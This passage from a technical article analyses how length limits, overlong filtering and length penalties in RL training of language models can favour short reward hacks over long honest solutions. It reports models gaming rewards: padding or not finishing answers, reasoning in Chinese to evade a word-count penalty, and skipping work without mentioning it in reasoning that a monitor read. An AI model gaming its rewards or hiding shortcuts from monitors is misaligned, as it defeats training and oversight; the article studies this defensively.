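A finished-only baseline doesn't fully prevent this. If a group contains one hack that passes and one that fails, training reinforces the first and discourages the second, so the model learns to hack more successfully. In the earlier example, where the limit stops every honest solution and one rollout in ten is a hack, about 10% of groups of eight contain both a passing and a failing hack. With a full-group baseline, all of the 28% of groups with a passing hack would reinforce hacking.

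Filtering also weakens the incentive to hard-code the visible examples as a last resort. If hard-coding earns a reward of 0.1 and the baseline is 0.31, the hard-coded response has an advantage of −0.21. That is better than the −0.31 for running into the limit when cut-off responses count as failures, but worse than the zero penalty for running into it with filtering. But on problems where almost nothing passes, a baseline computed over the full group falls below 0.1, and training reinforces hard-coding again.

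Published recipes often use the full-group baseline. *DAPO* computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole group. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, deliberately keeps unfinished rollouts in the advantage calculation but masks all their tokens. *Video-o3* (2026) does the same for a model that answers questions about long videos, computing each advantage over the full group and then multiplying it by a mask. In all three, a lone successful hack would keep its large advantage.

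Leaving out cut-off responses can also shrink the denominator of the loss, which increases the hack's influence further. If the group of eight again has a 500-token hack and seven cut-off responses of 16,000 tokens, a loss averaged over that group alone is divided by 500 tokens instead of 112,500, so each of the hack's tokens gets 225 times as much weight. The effect is much smaller if the average covers a large batch, as it does by default in the training library that verl's *Recipe* (2025) documents. A trainer can avoid the effect by setting the cut-off responses' advantages to zero but keeping their tokens in the denominator.

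### Effects on accuracy

The published comparisons of filtering measured accuracy, and none counted hacks. They can show whether the penalty on cut-off responses was hurting useful reasoning, but filtering's effect on hacking is still an inference from calculations like those above.

In *DAPO*, filtering out cut-off responses raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. This was the first in a series of additions to ordinary GRPO that ended with a score of 50. But according to the code documentation, most of the paper's experiments, including the best run, didn't use the filter because it overlapped with a penalty on long responses. The later gains therefore don't show what filtering adds to the other techniques. verl leaves the filter out, and its reproduction of the full recipe scored 52.

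Liu, Yang and colleagues compared training with and without filtering at each stage of a mathematics programme whose length limit rose in steps.

| Length limit | Effect of filtering on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8K | Clear gain |
| 16K | Smaller gain |
| 24K | Almost no difference |
| 32K | Loss of 1.2 to 2.9 points on four benchmarks |

At the start of the 8K stage, when about 30% of responses exceeded the limit, the penalties added a lot of noise to training. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise shrank as the limit rose. At 32K, they found that penalizing cut-off responses helped the model finish by making it more concise. They recommend filtering out cut-off responses early in training and penalizing them later.

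The stages differed in more than the length limit, since later ones used harder problems and each began with the model that the previous stage had produced with filtering. Some of the differences at 32K are also small. The paper estimates that an AIME 2024 score averaged over 64 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.0 for the difference between two such scores. The loss of 1.2 points on that benchmark could therefore easily be chance. The 2.9-point difference on a recent set of programming problems is better evidence.

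Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found a similar pattern while keeping the starting model fixed. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, one with instruction tuning and one without, on mathematics problems under several length limits. Filtering helped substantially at 8K, where more of the cut-off responses contained extended reasoning that still made sense. It helped much less at 20K, where many repeated themselves or failed to stop.

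Leaving cut-off responses out of the update protects useful work only if the length limit cuts some of it off. The same condition determines whether the limit gives short reward hacks an advantage, so filtering is most likely to reduce hacking where it also improves accuracy.

The model card *DeepCoder 14B Preview* credits filtering with a different benefit, better performance when the model is allowed longer responses than in training. Developers trained this programming model with a 32K limit, and its score on a coding benchmark rose from about 58% to 60.6% when they tested it at 64K. But the card compares the model with the one it started from, not with a copy trained without filtering, so it is uncertain whether filtering caused the gain.

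Liu, Yang and colleagues tested this and say their result contradicts DeepCoder's. When they raised the limit to 64K at test time, the model trained without filtering in the last stage still scored higher on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | With filtering, 32K → 64K | Without filtering, 32K → 64K |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 → 72.4 | 71.4 → 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 → 64.5 | 63.5 → 64.8 |
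| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 → 53.5 | 53.5 → 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 → 45.7 | 48.0 → 48.7 |

The two findings may be compatible, since filtering could help a model use a longer limit and still leave it with a lower score. On three of the four benchmarks, the filtered model gained half a point to a point more from the longer limit, though differences this small could be due to chance.

### Whether filtering lets responses run on

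The blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, argues that trainers should never filter this way. A penalty teaches the model to avoid running out of tokens, whereas masking is "the absence of pressure". Users still get responses that fail to finish, so training on a filtered set optimizes something different from what they see. Harder problems also tend to need longer reasoning, so the filter removes more of the training on them.

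Whether filtering removes the pressure to finish depends on the baseline. Let $a$ be the pass rate of finished responses and $T$ the share of all responses that are cut off. If cut-off responses count as failures, the average advantage is $aT$ for finished responses and $-a(1-T)$ for cut-off ones. The gap between them, $a$, measures how strongly training favours finishing. Filtering sets the advantage of cut-off responses to zero.

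| Treatment of cut-off responses | Gap in favour of finishing | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | $a$ | 0.56 |
| Filtered, full-group baseline | $aT$ | 0.25 |
| Filtered, finished-only baseline | 0 | 0 |

So filtering with a full-group baseline keeps a fraction $T$ of the original pressure to finish. In the main example, 45% of all responses are cut off, so 45% of the pressure remains. If 5% were cut off, 5% would remain, so the pressure fades as the model learns to finish. kalomaze's description is exact only for the finished-only baseline.

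Skywork-OR1, another open project, tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model under an 8K limit with both kinds of filtering and with none. The project found no clear benefit, a result that Liu, Yang and colleagues contrast with their own gain at the same limit.

| Treatment of cut-off responses | Cut-off rate | Accuracy of all rollouts | Accuracy of finished rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
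| Scored as failures | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Filtered, full-group baseline | In between | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Filtered, finished-only baseline | Rose | Fell | Rose |

The cut-off rates are in the order the calculation predicts. They also show a danger of the finished-only baseline, which looked best against short hacks in the earlier comparison but encourages a very long one. Under that baseline, a wrong answer has a negative advantage and a cut-off response has zero advantage. In the main example, finishing has a positive expected advantage only if the chance of being right exceeds 56%. Below that, running into the limit is better, so the model can raise its accuracy among finished responses by not finishing the hard ones. The Skywork-OR1 developers regarded this as a kind of reward hacking.

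With a full-group baseline, the threshold in the same example is 31%, so the incentive to run on is weaker but doesn't disappear.

When the developers tested the models with a 32K limit, all three treatments gave the same accuracy, and the model trained without filtering used its tokens more efficiently. They therefore left the filter out of their final recipe. Their result shows that the model could learn to write less under a tight limit without losing accuracy when the limit was later raised, but it doesn't rule out that the penalties did harm on some problems.

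*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found more support for kalomaze in programming tasks. When the researchers masked more of the cut-off responses, their models' responses grew faster and ended up closer to the maximum length. When they masked all cut-off responses, accuracy rose quickly and then fell. Responses grew despite the pressure against length that remained with a full-group baseline.

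They settled on a compromise, which masks a cut-off response only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is correct or incomplete, so a response with a finished but wrong program keeps its penalty.
- It isn't stuck in a loop, which they test by checking that the last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them.
- A random draw selects it, for example with a probability of 30%.

This conditional mask gave more stable training and higher final accuracy than masking none or all of the cut-off responses. However, the loop test looks weak because, taken literally, it catches only loops whose length divides 128. A response that repeats the same 100 tokens would count as non-repetitive.

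Partial masking also protects much less against hacks. If a full-group filter masks 30% of the cut-off responses in the main example, the average advantage of honest solutions rises from −0.01 to about +0.04, still below the hacks' +0.09. The trainer would have to mask about 65% to make the two equal. A masking rate that keeps training stable can therefore be too low to reverse training's preference for the hack.

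Liu, Liu and colleagues found mixed results. At a limit of 20K, models trained with filtering wrote longer responses than those trained without it, as kalomaze would expect. At 8K, filtering made responses shorter. The calculation above doesn't explain that, since filtering never increases the pressure to finish. The responses left in the update may have been mostly short and had more weight because the denominator was smaller. kalomaze acknowledges that filtering may sometimes favour shorter text by accident, but says nothing guarantees it.

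In the instruction-tuned model, the share of cut-off responses that were repeating endlessly rose during ordinary training, but fell and stayed low with filtering. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that filtering helped the model learn when to stop. However, the share could also fall because more responses without loops were cut off. If 8 of 20 cut-off responses are loops, the share is 40%. If filtering lets another 20 sensible responses run past the limit, the share drops to 20%, even though the number of loops hasn't changed.

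kalomaze's own example is Open-R1, a project by the company Hugging Face to reproduce DeepSeek's model. Its developers called filtering essential for stability, but later found that training reward rose while benchmark scores got worse. They attributed this to small batches. kalomaze suspects the filter, partly because one run with a large batch also seemed to be deteriorating, but concedes that too many other things differed to prove it.

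The objection is strongest when the limit is generous and most cut-off responses are unproductive. It is weaker at 8K, where two of the three groups found that filtering improved accuracy. kalomaze prefers alternatives such as penalizing length, fine-tuning the model on shorter responses before reinforcement learning, and keeping cut-off responses as failures. The last option restores the pressure to finish, but also the bias towards short hacks.

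### When the filter removes most of the data

Verma describes a run in which good responses often reached the length limit. The filter discarded most of the batch and left too few responses in each group for their rewards to differ, so the advantages fell to zero. Reward stopped improving, and the cause wasn't visible in the loss. Verma responded by raising the length limit instead of filtering.

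With a finished-only baseline, the share of groups with both a pass and a failure among their finished responses falls quickly as the limit stops more responses. Suppose that each group has eight responses and that half of the finished responses pass. Without cut-offs, 99% of groups contain both a pass and a failure. If the limit stops 70% of responses, only 51% of groups still have both among their finished responses, and if it stops 90%, only 10% do.

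The problems that lose their training signal are mostly hard ones, because their responses are cut off most often. If hacks are short, the groups that keep a signal on those problems are also more likely to contain a hack. Overall accuracy could still look good, since easier problems supply most of the updates.

### Agent runs that hit time or step limits

An agent's rollout can run out of tokens, steps or time. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a software agent trained with compact filtering, which extends overlong filtering to all three limits. This method masks any rollout that fills the model's context, reaches the maximum number of steps or runs for more than 20 minutes.

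Their main reason differs from *DAPO*'s. A software agent changes files as it works, so the tests can run on the files as they stand when a limit stops it. An agent may fix the bug in its first ten steps without realizing it, then edit unrelated files until it runs out of time. If the tests still pass, ordinary scoring reinforces the aimless edits along with the fix. With compact filtering, only rollouts that the agent deliberately submits can be reinforced, which is meant to encourage careful testing before submission.

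For agents, filtering can remove rewards as well as penalties. It raises the average advantage of honest work if cut-off honest attempts pass less often than the baseline, and lowers it if they pass more often. If 30% of the cut-off honest solutions in the main example passed anyway, honest work would earn 0.45 on average, already more than the hack's 0.4. The baseline would be 0.445, so a full-group filter would still help honest work, because the 30% pass rate is below the baseline. The filter would hurt honest work if most agents finished the real fix early and then kept going until they were cut off.

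A time limit may create the same bias as a token limit. An honest agent that runs a slow test suite after each change could time out, while one that hard-codes the expected outputs submits within a minute. Scoring a timeout as a failure would partly penalize the agent for delay caused by the environment.

In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, Together AI found that compact filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. During a run with the filter, the agent came to write less per step on average but take more steps. This is some evidence against the view that filtered models simply write more, although taking more steps can also bring the agent closer to a limit.

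*ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific codebases, also compared runs with and without a mask on cut-off rollouts. Without the mask, reward peaked and then collapsed. A mismatch between the model being updated and the one generating rollouts is an unlikely cause, because a standard measure of it stayed normal during the collapse. In the paper's two main runs, the share of rollouts that exhausted their budget fell from 39.5% to 6.6% on one codebase and from 34.1% to 23.8% on another. On the first codebase, the agent took fewer turns but wrote about as much in each, so it was finishing sooner.

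These results are more favourable to filtering than those from mathematics, perhaps because an agent has more to gain from finishing and submitting its work. But in both projects a higher reward could come from better solutions or better hacks, and it's impossible to tell which from the reward alone.

*Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks any rollout that exceeds the limit on turns or tokens, and also any that gives no final answer. This avoids discouraging long exploration, but it lets an agent escape the penalty for a wrong answer by giving none, even in a short response. Trainers can prevent this by masking only the rollouts that an external limit stopped, as *SynPlanResearch-R1* does.

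NVIDIA's documentation, *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, also includes filtering in its setup for training a software agent on 512 processors, with limits of 200 turns, one hour and 196,608 tokens. Each problem gets 32 rollouts, and a group that size is more likely than the group of eight to include a finished honest solution, but also more likely to include a rare hack. If the limits stop every honest attempt and the baseline is computed over the full group, a single passing hack among 32 rollouts has an advantage of about +5.6 after division by the standard deviation, about twice its advantage in the group of eight.

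## Penalties that grow with length

A penalty that grows with length replaces the sudden loss of reward at a hard limit with a gradual one. Long honest solutions can keep part of their reward, but responses that finish now also lose reward as they get longer.

### The soft overlong penalty

*DAPO* adds a length penalty to the verifier's score, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens. For a longer response of $\ell$ tokens it is

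$$-\frac{\ell - 16{,}384}{4{,}096},$$

which reaches −1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops.

A correct honest solution of 18,432 tokens is halfway through this range, so it earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A 2,000-token hack that passes earns 1. Under a hard limit of 16,384 tokens, the honest solution would have earned −1, so the gradual penalty narrows the gap between them from 2 to 0.5.

But a hard limit of 20,480 tokens with no penalty would have given both responses a reward of 1. The soft penalty penalizes long honest work less than a hard limit set where the penalty starts, but more than one set where it stops growing. The comparison with the higher limit may be fairer, because in both cases the developer pays to generate up to 20,480 tokens.

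The difference also shows up in the advantages. Suppose a group of eight contains the passing hack, five correct honest solutions of 18,432 tokens, and two short wrong answers:

| | Advantage of the hack | Advantage of each correct honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit of 16,384 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Soft penalty up to 20,480 | +1.15 | +0.44 |
| Hard limit of 20,480, no penalty | +0.58 | +0.58 |

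The soft penalty can still give hacks a higher average score than honest solutions. If honest solutions pass 60% of the time and hacks 40%, their average scores before the penalty are +0.2 and −0.2, so hacks score higher once the average deduction for honest solutions exceeds 0.4. If all honest solutions end within the penalty range, this happens when their average length exceeds about 18,000 tokens.

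The penalty applies to wrong answers too, so a cut-off response earns −2, while a short wrong answer earns −1. If one hack passes and the limit stops the other seven responses in the group, the penalty makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the usual advantages of +2.65 and −0.38. But if one hack passes, three short answers are wrong and four responses are cut off, the advantages are +2.32 for the hack, +0.26 for each short wrong answer and −0.77 for each cut-off response. Training then reinforces the wrong answers, including any failed hacks, just because they finished. Without the penalty, each would have had an advantage of −0.38. The penalty therefore strengthens the incentive to give up near the limit and submit any answer.

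*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) assigns a reward of 1 to correct answers, 0 to wrong answers and −1 to overlong responses. Under ordinary GRPO, these rewards would raise the advantage of the three wrong answers to +0.54.

The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the verifier's score. If correct and wrong answers scored 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, the same penalty would leave a correct solution near 20,480 tokens with almost no reward, like a short wrong answer. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, which documents a current training framework, uses *DAPO*'s token settings and converts scores from the 0-to-1 range to the −1-to-1 range.

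In *DAPO*'s cumulative table, adding the soft penalty raised the AIME 2024 score from 38 to 41, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the penalty. The table lists it on top of overlong filtering, which most of the paper's runs omitted, so the 41 may reflect both techniques or only the penalty. verl's reproduction of roughly the same stage scored 44, and that three-point difference between two versions of the same recipe is as large as the gain. *DAPO* also didn't look for hacks, and it used mathematics problems rewritten to have integer answers, which leave little room for guessing.

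### Brevity bonuses for responses that pass

A different design penalizes length only in responses that the verifier accepts. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used the reward

$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr).$$

Accuracy is 1 for an accepted response and 0 otherwise. The value $z$ is the response's length, measured in standard deviations above or below the mean length of accepted responses to the same problem. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns $z$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, which is below 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

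The comparison is within one problem, so a long solution to a hard problem doesn't lose reward just because easier problems take fewer tokens. Since the deduction is always smaller than 1, a long correct response still earns more than a wrong one. After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on simple arithmetic word problems with similar accuracy. On AIME 2024, it used 16% fewer tokens and scored slightly higher.

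An accepted hack receives the same brevity bonus as a correct solution of the same length. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a hack at $z = -1.5$ earns 0.93 and a correct honest solution at $z = +1.5$ earns 0.67. If the hack passes 40% of the time and the honest solution 60%, their average rewards are 0.37 and 0.40, compared with 0.4 and 0.6 without the bonus. A hack that passed 44% of the time would have a higher average reward than the honest solution.

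There is a limit to this effect. An accepted honest solution earns at least $1-\alpha$ and an accepted hack at most 1, so the bonus can put the hack ahead only if

$$p > q(1-\alpha),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the pass rates of hacks and honest solutions. This is the earlier condition for a hard limit with $\alpha$ in place of the cut-off rate. In terms of average reward, a penalty with $\alpha = 0.4$ can never do more harm than a length limit that stops 40% of honest solutions. A developer who uses both gets both effects. If a limit also stopped half of the honest solutions in the example, their average would fall to 0.20, and the hack would be well ahead.

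The problem is worse when every response in a group passes. Such a group ordinarily has no effect on the model, but the bonus makes the rewards differ by length alone. Suppose seven honest solutions of 10,000 tokens and one hack of 500 tokens all pass. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the hack gets a reward of 0.97 and each honest solution gets 0.76. Arora and Zanette subtract the average reward of the other responses and don't divide by the standard deviation, so the hack's advantage is +0.21 and each honest solution's is −0.03.

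If the advantages were divided by the standard deviation, as in GRPO, they would be +2.65 and −0.38, the same as if all seven honest solutions had failed. A much smaller $\alpha$ wouldn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks along with it.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* includes a method, DRPO, that avoids the negative advantages. It gives shorter correct responses more weight but compares lengths only among correct responses, so each one gets some reinforcement. With DRPO, training would no longer discourage the seven honest solutions, though it would still reinforce the hack more than any of them.

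### Side effects of a brevity bonus

A 2026 study looked for side effects of this reward. It trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's formula, mostly with $\alpha = 0.4$ for 100 steps, and compared the result with the original model and a version trained without the penalty. The penalized model remained accurate on competition mathematics. The tests for side effects used tasks very different from the training problems, so they show how the pressure to be brief affects the model beyond those problems.

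In one test, the model had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single misspelled word. The original model usually recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the penalized model. In half of its failures, the penalized model had decided at the start to check whole paragraphs at a time and then reported no errors. With 100 attempts per model, the drop is about 2.3 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. When prompted to work step by step, the penalized model returned to the slower method, so it could still do the task properly.

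Another test asked the model to turn one method of a class into a separate function and return the complete code. The most heavily compressed version often wrote the new function, copied the class up to the point where the old method had been, and stopped. This greatly reduced accuracy on two tasks. None of the dropped methods needed a change, and when the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need one, performance recovered fully. The model was skipping tedious copying but still making the necessary edits. It didn't mention this choice in its reasoning, and a language model that read the reasoning couldn't detect it.

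The results for honesty about hints went the other way. The researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The more training had shortened a model's responses, the more often its reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. At the strongest penalty, about 59% of this increase remained after adjusting for response length. The penalized model was also more likely to report using the hint when asked afterwards. Counting any mention of the hint, even one that the model dismissed, instead reproduced an earlier finding that acknowledgment declines.

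The researchers also saw more curt refusals of requests involving fraud, but no notable change in tone or factual errors in ordinary conversations. They concluded that none of the side effects was critically bad, which seems fair based on these tests, especially as the refactoring shortcut disappeared when it would have broken the program.

The training problems offered no loophole, so the study couldn't show whether the bonus helps a hack spread. The spelling test is the most relevant result because the model chose a shorter method before it was clear whether that method would work. In training with a weak verifier, the shorter method could be a hack that passes.

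Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether shorter reasoning is still useful for oversight. They trained three models with a hard length limit, a target length stated in the prompt, or a reward for responses that were shorter than others to the same problem. In 11 of 15 settings, the reasoning became a worse guide to how the model would answer similar questions, mainly because the answers became less consistent.

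The results were better on whether the reasoning revealed an outside influence on the answer. A monitor could tell when a user's views had swayed the model, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. It did worse when a medical question contained a misleading cue and the target was only 512 tokens. On Qwen3-4B, a detection score that combines sensitivity and specificity fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some responses no longer mentioned the cue, and others presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument. A monitor may therefore still catch hacks under moderate penalties but miss them under severe ones, although none of these tests involved hacking.

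A model can also hack the length penalty itself. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitoring, but models learned to reason in Chinese. This presumably lowered the count because written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

### When training collapses into short answers

Length rewards can make a model stop reasoning even when short answers don't pass. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a brevity bonus for correct answers. In some runs they also added a length-dependent deduction for wrong answers. The table shows results on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, after 1,200 steps.

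| Weight of the deduction for wrong answers | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| None, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| None, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that even a tiny length penalty on wrong answers makes collapse practically inevitable. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO magnifies these small differences by dividing by the group's standard deviation. With two wrong answers, the shorter gets an advantage of +1 and the longer gets −1, whether their lengths differ by ten tokens or ten thousand.

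The evidence for this explanation is weak. All three runs with the deduction collapsed, but so did one of the two without it. The explanation also assumes that the deduction grows with length, but in the printed reward formula it shrinks as a wrong answer gets longer. The table better supports the claim that a brevity bonus on correct answers can be enough to destroy reasoning.

*DAPO* is partly protected from the problem in groups of wrong answers. Its length penalty starts only at 16,384 tokens, and its dynamic sampling filters groups by accuracy, not by final reward, so it discards a group of wrong answers even if their length penalties differ. verl lets the trainer filter by final reward instead, which would keep such a group.

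Lee and colleagues' remedy rewards brevity only in correct answers and reduces the pressure to be brief when accuracy falls. It cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62% with accuracy close to the original. But accuracy here means the share of answers that pass the verifier, so if the model switched to short hacks that pass, measured accuracy would hold steady or rise, and the pressure to be brief would remain.

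### Restricting the pressure to easy problems

Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT), which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Anti-Length Shift*, applies length pressure only where the model already succeeds every time. It leaves the reward formula alone. After sampling 32 responses to a problem, it checks whether all of them passed. If so, it trims any response that is longer than

$$T = \mu + 3\sigma_L,$$

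where $\mu$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's lengths. It skips trims of fewer than 32 tokens. The verifier then grades the trimmed text again, and a response that has lost its answer fails.

If even one response to a problem fails, DOT trims nothing, so it adds no pressure toward shorter responses on most hard problems. It affected only about 0.5% of responses, but it changed the model considerably, because a group in which every response passes would otherwise have had no effect on training. The model's word choices became so predictable that Wu, Chen and colleagues had to add another term to the loss to preserve variety.

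An accepted hack counts towards the group's mean and standard deviation, but the three-deviation rule still protects honest solutions fairly well. If all the hacks have one length and all the honest solutions another, DOT trims the honest ones only when they make up less than a tenth of the group. It trims nothing from a group of 16 hacks and 16 honest solutions, but with 29 hacks and three honest solutions it can trim all three, giving each an advantage of about −3.1. DOT would therefore do little to help a hack spread at first, but it could help eliminate honest solutions once the hack dominated.

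DOT also doesn't remove the hard limit. Its training runs stopped responses at 8,000 or 4,000 tokens:

| Model | AIME 2024 before training | After, 8K limit | After, 4K limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 30.0% | 52.2% | 43.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 62.6% | 54.8% |
| 32 billion | 72.4% | 73.2% | 65.3% |

The gains include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much DOT contributed on its own. At every size, scores were about 8 to 9 points lower with the tighter limit. Sparing hard problems from trimming doesn't help if the limit still cuts off their solutions.

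Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, penalize length only in correct responses, only once training accuracy is improving steadily, and only when a response is longer than the shortest correct one by more than a set tolerance. They report 33% shorter responses on mathematics problems, with no loss of performance.

The delay gives honest solutions time to develop before the penalty starts. But comparing lengths with the minimum is risky if the verifier accepts hacks. One passing hack of 500 tokens could put every honest solution in the group outside the tolerance, whereas under DOT it would barely move the threshold. And if hacks cause the improvement in training accuracy, they also trigger the penalty.

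*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* scales its penalty by $1 - e^{-\alpha\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the number of correct responses in the group. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor is 0.18 when two responses pass and 0.55 when eight do, so hard problems get a weaker penalty. A hack that often passes would make a hard problem look easy and so increase its penalty.

### Separating long correct responses from long wrong ones

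A trainer who lets responses run past the desired length can see which of them are correct. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, in experiments using about 200,000 GPU-hours in total. In their main setup, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could write up to 16,000 tokens on mathematics problems, but a correct answer earned a reward only if the response stayed within a target of 4,000 tokens. They then tried excluding different responses from the update.

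| Responses left out | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct but over the target | Longer responses and higher accuracy than with none left out |
| All wrong responses | Reasoning collapsed |
| Correct but over the target, and short wrong ones | Reasoning collapsed |
| Everything over the target | After about 200 steps, the model began writing overlong, mostly wrong responses |

The first option resembles overlong filtering but exempts only correct long responses from the penalty. In the main example, with the target in place of the limit and a full-group baseline, it raises the average advantage of honest work from −0.01 to +0.08, close to the hacks' +0.09. That is less than the +0.145 from filtering every long response, but the first option still penalizes long attempts that fail.

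Both collapses happen because short wrong answers are left out of the update. Every short response that remains has passed, so training teaches the model that short responses are correct. A failed hack is usually a short wrong answer, so leaving these answers out would also remove the penalty for trying hacks that seldom work.

The model's reasoning also collapsed when Wu, Xu and colleagues trained it only on problems that it solved at most half the time. They attribute this to the scarcity of correct responses, which let the length penalty dominate. Training was most stable on problems that the model usually solved, and results on hard benchmarks were similar. With a weak verifier, the few successes on hard problems could well be hacks, and the length penalty would then push the model toward a short response that passes.

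Their best balance of accuracy and length came from stopping every response at 4,000 tokens. They suggest this works better than the 16,000-token version because it also shortens failed responses, so successes and failures differ less in length. For honest problem-solving, then, a hard limit can be a better way to save tokens than a more elaborate reward.

The study also found that models trained only on mathematics wrote less on programming tasks. A length penalty that is harmless on problems with reliable answers could therefore affect how a model approaches code with weaker tests.

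### Making short failures expensive

Most of these designs favor short responses or at least don't penalize them. The cosine reward in Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025), *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also gives short correct responses more reward than long ones, but it penalizes short wrong responses more than long ones. This is meant to make the model think longer when it is unlikely to be right.

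In one configuration, Yang and colleagues lowered the reward for a correct answer from +2 to +1 as its length approached the limit, and raised the reward for a wrong answer from −10 to 0. Both rewards followed half a cosine wave, so they changed slowly at both ends of the range. A response that reached the limit got −10.

This penalizes unreliable hacks heavily. With the configuration's limit of 14,336 tokens, a 500-token hack gets a reward of almost exactly +2 if it passes and −10 if it fails. An honest solution of 10,000 tokens gets about +1.2 if it passes and −2.1 if it fails.

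| | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest solution, 60% correct, none cut off | −0.1 |
| Honest solution, 60% correct when finished, half cut off | −5.1 |
| Hack that passes 40% of the time | −5.2 |
| Hack that passes 80% of the time | −0.4 |
| Hack that always passes | +2.0 |

Under a plain reward of 1 or 0, the hack that passes 40% of the time overtakes honest work when the limit cuts off a third of honest solutions. Under the cosine reward, this happens only when the limit cuts off just over half. With no cut-offs, honest work under the cosine reward even earns more than the hack that passes 80% of the time. But a hack that always works gets the highest reward available, and reaching the limit earns −10, so cut-offs greatly reduce the average reward for honest work.

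Yang and colleagues designed the cosine reward for stability, not to prevent hacking. With an ordinary reward, their models wrote longer and longer responses until they reached a 16,000-token limit, and accuracy fell to almost zero. The cosine reward stabilized both length and accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the average over four benchmarks from 45.1% to 46.9% after 80 steps.

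Penalizing short wrong answers more than long ones lets a model reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by padding it. After enough training, the Llama model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them. To counter this, Yang and colleagues penalized repeated sequences of tokens, which made responses shorter and improved results.

The target-length method that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested also removes the automatic benefit of being short, because it deducts reward in proportion to how far a response's length is from the target in either direction. With a target of 3,000 tokens, a 500-token hack loses as much reward as a 5,500-token honest solution. Here too, a model could avoid the deduction by adding 2,500 tokens of filler to the hack, but to avoid it with the honest solution, the model would have to do the same work in fewer tokens.

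## Raising the length limit

Raising the length limit lets more honest solutions finish but does not help hacks that already fit within it. In the main example, the limit cuts off half of the honest solutions, and those that finish pass 60% of the time. If a higher limit cuts off a tenth of honest solutions instead, their average reward rises from 0.3 to $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, while hacks still earn 0.4. If one rollout in ten is a hack, the average advantage before division by the standard deviation rises from −0.01 to +0.01 for honest solutions and falls from +0.09 to −0.13 for hacks.

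This assumes that attempts that finish only because of the higher limit pass as often as those that already finished. If they instead pass at a rate $c$, lowering the cut-off rate from $t_1$ to $t_2$ adds $c(t_1 - t_2)$ to the honest average. Here that gives $0.3 + 0.4c$, which exceeds the hack's 0.4 only if $c$ is above 0.25. If most of the cut-off attempts were making no progress, the higher limit mainly makes failed attempts longer.

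Raising the limit can't put honest solutions ahead if hacks pass more often than honest solutions would with no limit. In the example, honest solutions that pass 60% of the time still lose to a hack that passes 70% of the time, so the developer has to fix the verifier instead. Based on the earlier figures for hard problems in *X-Coder*, raising the limit from 20,000 to 32,000 reasoning tokens would put honest solutions ahead of a hack that passed 30% of the time, but not one that passed 50% of the time.

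### Whether the cut-off rate stays low

Models often write longer responses when the limit is raised, and the cut-off rate can then climb again. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 104-billion-parameter model under limits of 16K and 32K. Responses were nearly twice as long under the higher limit but earned only marginally more reward. During training, responses also grew longer on simple problems that the model already solved at the first attempt. Tang and colleagues attribute the growth to token-level averaging, which gives long responses more weight. When they weighted every response equally, length stayed flat.

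*MiniMax-M1* (2025) raised its limit from 40K to 80K in five steps. One signal for the next increase was that the longest 1% of responses were nearing the current limit. The paper traces a problem late in each stage to failed responses, which lengthened much faster than correct ones and often reached the limit first. When this happens, $c$ is probably low, and raising the limit further would help honest work less than the cut-off rate suggests.

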